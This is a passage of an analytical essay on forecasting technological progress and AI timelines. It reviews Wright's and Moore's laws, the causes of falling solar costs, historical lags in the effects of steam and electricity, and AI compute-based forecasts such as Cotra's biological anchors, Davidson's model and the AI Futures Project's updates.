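Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They chose a past date, fitted each law to the data available by then, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Their records ran for 10 to 39 years and included chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the law. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. It found that when one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction.

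Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined output and time. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from their comparison. The same problem could affect AI, where the main statistical estimates also come from formulas with separate effects for scale and time. When Ho and colleagues tested their formula, they could still use data from later language models to predict earlier ones. Fitting the formula to models up to 2020 and forecasting the next three years would be a harder test.

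Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two after 11 years to about five after 21.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly errors should grow. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so an unusually good year lowers the starting point for every later year. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, then τ years ahead

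expected squared error = K² × (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, and τ² / m comes from misjudging the trend. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 × K after one year, 4.5 × K after five and 14 × K after twenty. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year error is about half as large.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with distance as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. At the longest distances, progress was slightly slower than forecast. But in a later test on six energy technologies, described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), costs tended to fall faster than any of the methods predicted, including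 expert judgement.

The 53 technologies are also a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Forecasters in the early days of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. American experts underestimated its cost by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

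Fast-improving technologies were harder to predict. In this sample, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. Software progress of 3× a year is a rate of 1.10, which would make K about 0.86. A five-year forecast based on ten years of data would then have a central estimate of 243× and a typical error of a factor of 14 in either direction. This is only a rough guide, because software's rate is outside the range of the sample, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of 0.84. But it suggests that long extrapolations of AI software progress should have a much wider range than the statistical error in the yearly rate would imply.

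### What made solar modules cheaper

A rule can forecast well without explaining anything. The cost of solar modules, or panels, has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s, as Wright's law would have it. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, looked for the reasons. They began with an equation based on how manufacturers make the modules:

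cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (power output × yield)

Yield is the share of production that is not faulty. Each of the other parts has its own variables. Power output, for example, depends on the area of the silicon wafers and on efficiency, the share of sunlight that the module turns into electricity. Plant costs, such as labour and equipment, fall by 46 per cent per module when a plant becomes ten times as large.

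To calculate each variable's contribution, Kavlak and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the ratio of its final value to its initial value and multiplied it by a typical value of the costs the variable affects. Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent, and the logarithm of 13 / 8 is 0.49. Efficiency affects all three costs, whose typical values for the period add up to $12.33 per watt. Efficiency therefore contributed about $6 of the $25 fall in cost, or 24 per cent. This method divides the joint gains among the variables, and the contributions add up exactly to the total.

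The cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The first three columns of percentages are from the study, and the last column combines the study's two periods on a logarithmic scale.

| Variable | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012, in dollars | 1980–2012, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% | 19% |
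| Silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Amount of silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% | 13% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% | −1% |

Modules were so expensive in 1980 that the first period accounts for 89 per cent of the fall measured in dollars, but only 60 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Plant size mattered mainly in the second period, so its share is higher on the logarithmic scale, at 19 per cent rather than 11, which equals the share for efficiency. The factors behind AI progress multiply, so the logarithmic column is the better model for AI.

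Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each variable to a broader cause. They credited efficiency, wafer area and the amount of silicon to research, and yield to learning by doing. They split the other materials evenly between research and economies of scale. Measured in dollars, research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for only 7 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, research accounts for 54 per cent and economies of scale for 30 per cent. These assignments are judgements, and learning by doing would get more credit if it also helped manufacturers use less silicon. Wright's law described solar modules well even though learning by doing, its usual explanation, accounts for little of the fall.

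The estimates also depend on the choice of equation. In an earlier study, Gregory Nemet attributed 46 per cent of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, compared with 8 per cent in the study by Kavlak and colleagues. Nemet let plant size affect every cost, while Kavlak and colleagues let it affect every cost except materials.

AI researchers could write a similar equation for hardware, calculating the cost of delivered compute from chip prices, power use, speed and utilization. Software is harder to model this way. Solar engineers know how wafer thickness affects the amount of silicon in a module, but AI researchers have no formula for how new training text or a new training method affects a model's abilities, so they have to train the model to find out.

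Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in solar costs, because sales paid for larger plants and private research. The estimate assumes that private firms produced half of the gains from research. Sales of AI chips also pay for chip research and factories, so laboratories' spending probably leads indirectly to some hardware progress, even though accounts of effective compute list spending and hardware progress separately.

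### Measuring the service instead of the device

Solar modules all produce electricity, so a watt in 1980 is comparable with a watt in 2012. Few products are so easy to compare over time. William Nordhaus, who later measured the cost of computing, chose to study light because the service had stayed the same while the devices providing it changed. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his series, which runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992. A lumen is a unit of visible light, so the series shows how long a person had to work to get a fixed amount of light from whatever source was available.

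Conventional price indexes track the prices of things people buy for lighting, such as lamps and fuel. If a new lamp gives the same light for a tenth of the electricity, and the prices of lamps and electricity stay the same, the index does not move, although light has become much cheaper. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that such indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, which is an error of less than 4 per cent a year.

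For AI, FLOP per dollar measures the device, and the price of an answer at a given quality measures the service. A record of chip prices alone would leave out all software progress, much as a record of electricity prices leaves out improvements in lamps. However, the service AI provides changes more over time than light does. People can now pay an AI system to write a whole program, which no 2019 model could do at any price, so a price series for that service cannot go back to 2019.

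### Effects that arrive late

A technology can improve quickly for a long time before it contributes much to the economy. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to British growth, and found that it peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's engine. The working paper, Crafts (2003), calculates this contribution by adding the effect of having more steam power per worker to the saving from making that power more cheaply.

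From 1870 to 1910, steam engines other than locomotives earned about 2.2 per cent of national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved £37.7 million on 9.66 million horsepower, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over the 40 years, that saving adds another 0.05 points a year. Railways contributed 0.07 points a year.

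| Period | Yearly efficiency gain in steam power | Contribution of steam and railways to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 2.8% | 0.01 points |
| 1800–1830 | 0% (assumed) | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1850 | 1.2% | 0.20 points |
| 1850–1870 | 3.5% | 0.38 points |
| 1870–1910 | 1.7% | 0.21 points |

Steam engines improved faster in the first period than in the last, but contributed far less because few people used them. Even in 1830, steam supplied no more power than water wheels. Engines also needed a lot of coal until builders learned to use high-pressure steam safely. Crafts left out indirect benefits, such as larger and better-placed factories. He thinks including them would strengthen the finding that steam mattered most after 1850.

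Steam's contribution never reached the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality. Crafts roughly estimates that this adjustment added a little under 0.2 points to the American figure.

Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect on American growth. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network, but David (1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach half. Factory owners had built multi-storey factories around a single steam engine, which drove every machine through belts, so they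 had to redesign them to get the full benefit of electricity. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) connects the sharp rise in manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new factory designs.

This delay is a problem for any method that relies on timing. An economist who compared each year's growth with that year's new motors would have credited electricity with almost none of the growth in 1900, and might have credited factory designers with most of the gains in the 1920s. The same can happen with chips and software. Graphics chips were on sale for years before researchers used them to train large neural networks, and the improvement then seemed to come from software.

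The lengths of the delays are much less useful for AI. David (1989) warned that even his comparison between electricity and computers had many limits if taken literally. The delays also concern the growth of whole economies, while most evidence on AI concerns what the systems can do. A laboratory can adopt a new training method in its next model without waiting for anyone to rebuild a factory.

### Sudden jumps

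All of these forecasting rules assume fairly steady progress. To see how often that assumption fails, AI Impacts searched the history of 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. If a measure had been growing by 2 per cent a year and suddenly rose tenfold, the jump would count as 116 years of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten clear jumps of more than a century and another five of between ten and a hundred years.

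The researchers chose trends they thought might contain large jumps, so these counts do not give the chance of a jump in a typical technology, and AI Impacts (2015) treats the frequency as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The study does show that large jumps happen and that a smooth record does not rule one out.

The yardstick is hard to apply to a field that already moves as fast as AI. At 3× a year, ten years of software progress is a 59,000-fold gain, so almost no single invention could produce even a moderate jump by this measure. A method that suddenly made training ten times as efficient would count as only about two years of progress, although it would cut the compute needed to train a dangerous system by 90 per cent.

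## From measured inputs to forecasts of AI

The best-known forecasting models for AI assume that progress has no sudden jumps. Their designers estimate how much effective compute a future system would need, then project how spending, hardware and software will change to find the year when that amount is reached. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Cotra's biological anchors

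In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth. She based the compute required on six comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain and by all brains in evolutionary history. The resulting range covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* questioned whether it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Using her projections of spending, hardware and software, Cotra estimated a probability of about 46 per cent that the compute would be affordable by 2050.

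Cotra said she had spent less time on software than on any other main part of the model. She started from the AlexNet comparison, in which the compute needed halved every 16 months, and a summary of Grace's six domains, with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She lengthened these to between 2 and 3.5 years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not do so for a transformative system, since nobody had trained one.

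This turned out to be the weakest input. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra came close on spending and compute per dollar but expected software efficiency to grow by 30 per cent a year, when it grew by 200 per cent. The longer halving times explain less than a third of that error. Even the unadjusted AlexNet rate, 1.68× a year, is less than half of that 3× growth on a logarithmic scale. The blog's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target, and new methods save more compute on hard ones. This conclusion depends on the 3× estimate, which is uncertain, though few published estimates are as low as Cotra's.

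Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth in effective compute at 3.6× a year, the actual growth at 10.7×, and the distance to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7 at the actual rate. Correcting only the software rate raises the expected growth to 8.3× a year and shortens the time to 13 years, so software accounts for most of the ten-year difference. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for using single values for software and hardware progress instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. In the model, dates as early as many forecasters now expect had a probability of under 10 per cent.

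### The tournament's forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Some questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's answers with Cotra's. The table converts halving and doubling times into yearly growth and adds recent estimates.

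| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million (GPT-4.5, early 2025) |
| Growth in that cost | 1.32× a year | 1.09× a year | 3.5× a year |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.32× a year | 1.18× a year | 1.3× a year |
| Growth in software efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× a year | 1.5× a year | About 3× a year |

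Cotra's growth rates cover 2025 to 2100 and the superforecasters' cover 2024 to 2050, or to 2030 for software, so a few years of fast growth cannot refute them. The forecasts for the near future are easier to judge. By 2023, the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run was already too low. Both forecasts of the level of compute per dollar were also too low, though Cotra's was closer. The superforecasters were more accurate on software, but their question covered only image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster progress.

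The superforecasters' low spending forecasts came partly from their method. Many started from current costs and added a modest multiple, while Cotra worked backward from what companies might pay for a transformative system. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20 per cent chance of affordable compute by 2050 and moves the median date to about 2090. Spending growth is the largest cause of the difference.

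The superforecasters probably did not accept the model. Their inputs give about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 in the model, but when asked directly, they gave a median answer of 3.75 per cent. Better measurements of hardware and software would not have settled a disagreement that large.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model also projects effective compute but lets the inputs affect each other. In the model, more spending on research speeds up progress in hardware and software, and AI that can do some of the research speeds it up further. According to the abstract on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value.

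In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5× a year. A 2025 update by John Crox used 12×. Without help from AI, a 10,000-fold increase takes 10 years at the first rate and 3.7 at the second.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, and that Crox got 2030 by using Epoch AI's newer figures on compute and software. Those figures account for only about half of the change, moving full automation from 2040 to 2034 in the central scenario. The rest came from reducing the effective compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which Crox based on a rough guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks.

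### If compute growth slows

Crox's update made the inputs grow faster, but they could also slow down. Suppose that a goal needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The numbers here are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research enough for progress to sustain itself. The time needed is

years = ln 1,000 / (ln of yearly compute growth + ln of yearly software growth)

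| Case | Compute | Software | Calculation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates continue | 5× | 3× | 6.91 / 2.71 | 2.6 |
| Compute slows and software does not | 2× | 3× | 6.91 / 1.79 | 3.9 |
| Compute slows and software slows in proportion | 2× | 1.6× | 6.91 / 1.17 | 5.9 |

In the last case, the logarithm of compute growth falls from 1.61 to 0.69, or 43 per cent of its old value, and the logarithm of software growth falls by the same proportion. Slower compute growth alone delays the goal by 1.3 years. If software growth depends on compute growth, the delay is another 2 years longer.

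Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast on the assumption in the last row. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. For software they used Jones's formula for ideas, with experiment compute as the only research input. Since ideas get harder to find, a steady pace of software progress then requires steadily growing compute, and in the long run

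growth of software = (λ / β) × growth of experiment compute

If laboratories split their compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, then

growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ / β) × growth of compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Everything on the right multiplies compute growth, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon.

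The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the news. In this scenario, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward, and a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the system has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown.

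To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single value of e explained 91 per cent of the variation within families, or 95 per cent after adjusting for how the developers had divided compute between network size and data. The comparison gives reasonable support for a steady link between compute and the horizon, but it covers only two model families, and most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. It also does not test whether software progress depends on compute, which is the assumption behind the longest delays.

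The results also did not rule out some diminishing returns to compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for these, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Including human researchers as a second research input made less difference. With estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The same estimates put the 1,000-fold example at about 4.9 years if hiring continues at that pace.

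The calendar dates are probably too late now. They assume a steady seven-month doubling time since 2019, but Astral Codex Ten describes a kink in the trend around 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute is also hard to reconcile with a strictly proportional rule, unless experiment compute grew faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, predicted that limits on compute would have a milder effect, slowing the trend somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown.

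### Coding speed and revenue as anchors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, models the rate of software progress as depending on compute, human researchers and the help they get from AI, instead of assuming a fixed yearly rate. One of its main milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

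The AI Futures Project's model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The group originally derived this estimate from time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to derive it, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on how much revenue the leading AI company earns.

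Kokotajlo's simple version of the coding method assumes that AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The time remaining is

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.5×, the date would be 5 months later. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, it would be 6 months earlier.

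Both numbers are hard to measure. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR considered an underestimate because of who took part. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from two surveys at Anthropic, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change of method. Taken literally, the surveys imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo used a longer one because the newest model was above trend and two colleagues thought progress was slower.

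The group fits a curve to past revenue and guesses how much the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In this model, the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the group can convert a revenue target into a compute requirement. However, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

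All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same people chose the parameters and the full model uses the same projections of effective compute each time. Those projections had not changed since December 2025. The August version improved the treatment of software. Software improvements now have to go into a new training run before they make the leading model better, which slows the later acceleration. The model also accounts for AI already speeding up research. An earlier approximation ignored this, which made the forecast too early.

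### Which measurements would change forecasts most

The 1,000-fold example gives a rough idea of which uncertainties matter. Each row except the second changes one thing from the starting case of 5× compute growth and 3× software growth. The second row starts from slower compute growth.

| Uncertainty | Range | Years to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth, if software slows in proportion | 5× to 2× a year | 2.6 to 5.9 |
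| Dependence of software on compute, if compute grows 2× | None to full | 3.9 to 5.9 |
| Effective compute required | 100× to 10,000× | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| Software progress | 10× to 2× a year | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Compute per dollar, with the same growth in spending | 1.43× to 1.3× a year | 2.5 to 2.6 |

Future compute growth is therefore the most useful thing to track, through chip orders, data-centre construction and company budgets. The second most useful is how much software progress depends on compute, which laboratories could measure by giving research teams different amounts of it. A more precise figure for compute per dollar would change the forecast date by only about a month, though it would help show how long laboratories can afford to keep expanding.

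This ordering partly reflects the ranges in the table. Cotra's range for the requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, compared with two in the table, and each order of magnitude takes about 10 months at current rates. For distant goals, the requirement could easily matter more than everything else.

Forecasts can seem to depend more on the rate of software progress than they do. If compute growth falls to 2× a year and software progress doesn't depend on compute, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 5.0 years with 2× annual software progress and 2.3 years with 10×. This comparison uses the same requirement for both rates, but forecasters often infer the requirement from how much past growth in effective compute improved AI. If software grew 10× a year, last year's improvement took a 50-fold increase in effective compute instead of 15-fold, so reaching the same goal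 requires a larger increase. For a goal that is 2.6 years away at the recent pace of improvement, the slower compute growth extends the time to 4.2 years with 2× software progress and 3.3 years with 10×. The difference is less than a year, while whether software progress depends on compute changes the forecast by two years.

### Forecasting capability directly

A more basic objection to these models is that effective compute may be a poor guide to what AI can do. The AI Futures Project now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead, partly because effective compute depends on the chosen measure of performance, and partly because it increasingly doubts that a single quantity of training compute determines capability. Models can also improve by using more compute for each answer.

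Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger objection to Cotra's model, arguing that a new approach to AI might not fit into any steady rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such shift has happened so far and that progress has mostly been smooth and measurable. That is a fair defence of the method up to now, but it provides little evidence about goals that nobody has reached.

The simplest alternative is to extrapolate capability itself. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. On this trend, a score 36 points above today's best model is about 2.6 years away, whatever the split between compute, data and algorithms. The forecaster does not have to estimate secret training runs or correct for distillation. Extrapolation also includes gains from reasoning, which many estimates of software progress miss.

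But extrapolating the trend assumes that its causes will continue. Someone who expects compute growth to fall from 5× to 2× still needs to know how much of those 14 points came from compute, and whether the rest also depends on compute. New methods can also change the trend. Models that do not reason before answering have gained only 6 points a year, so a forecast based on those models alone would have missed more than half of the progress since 2024.
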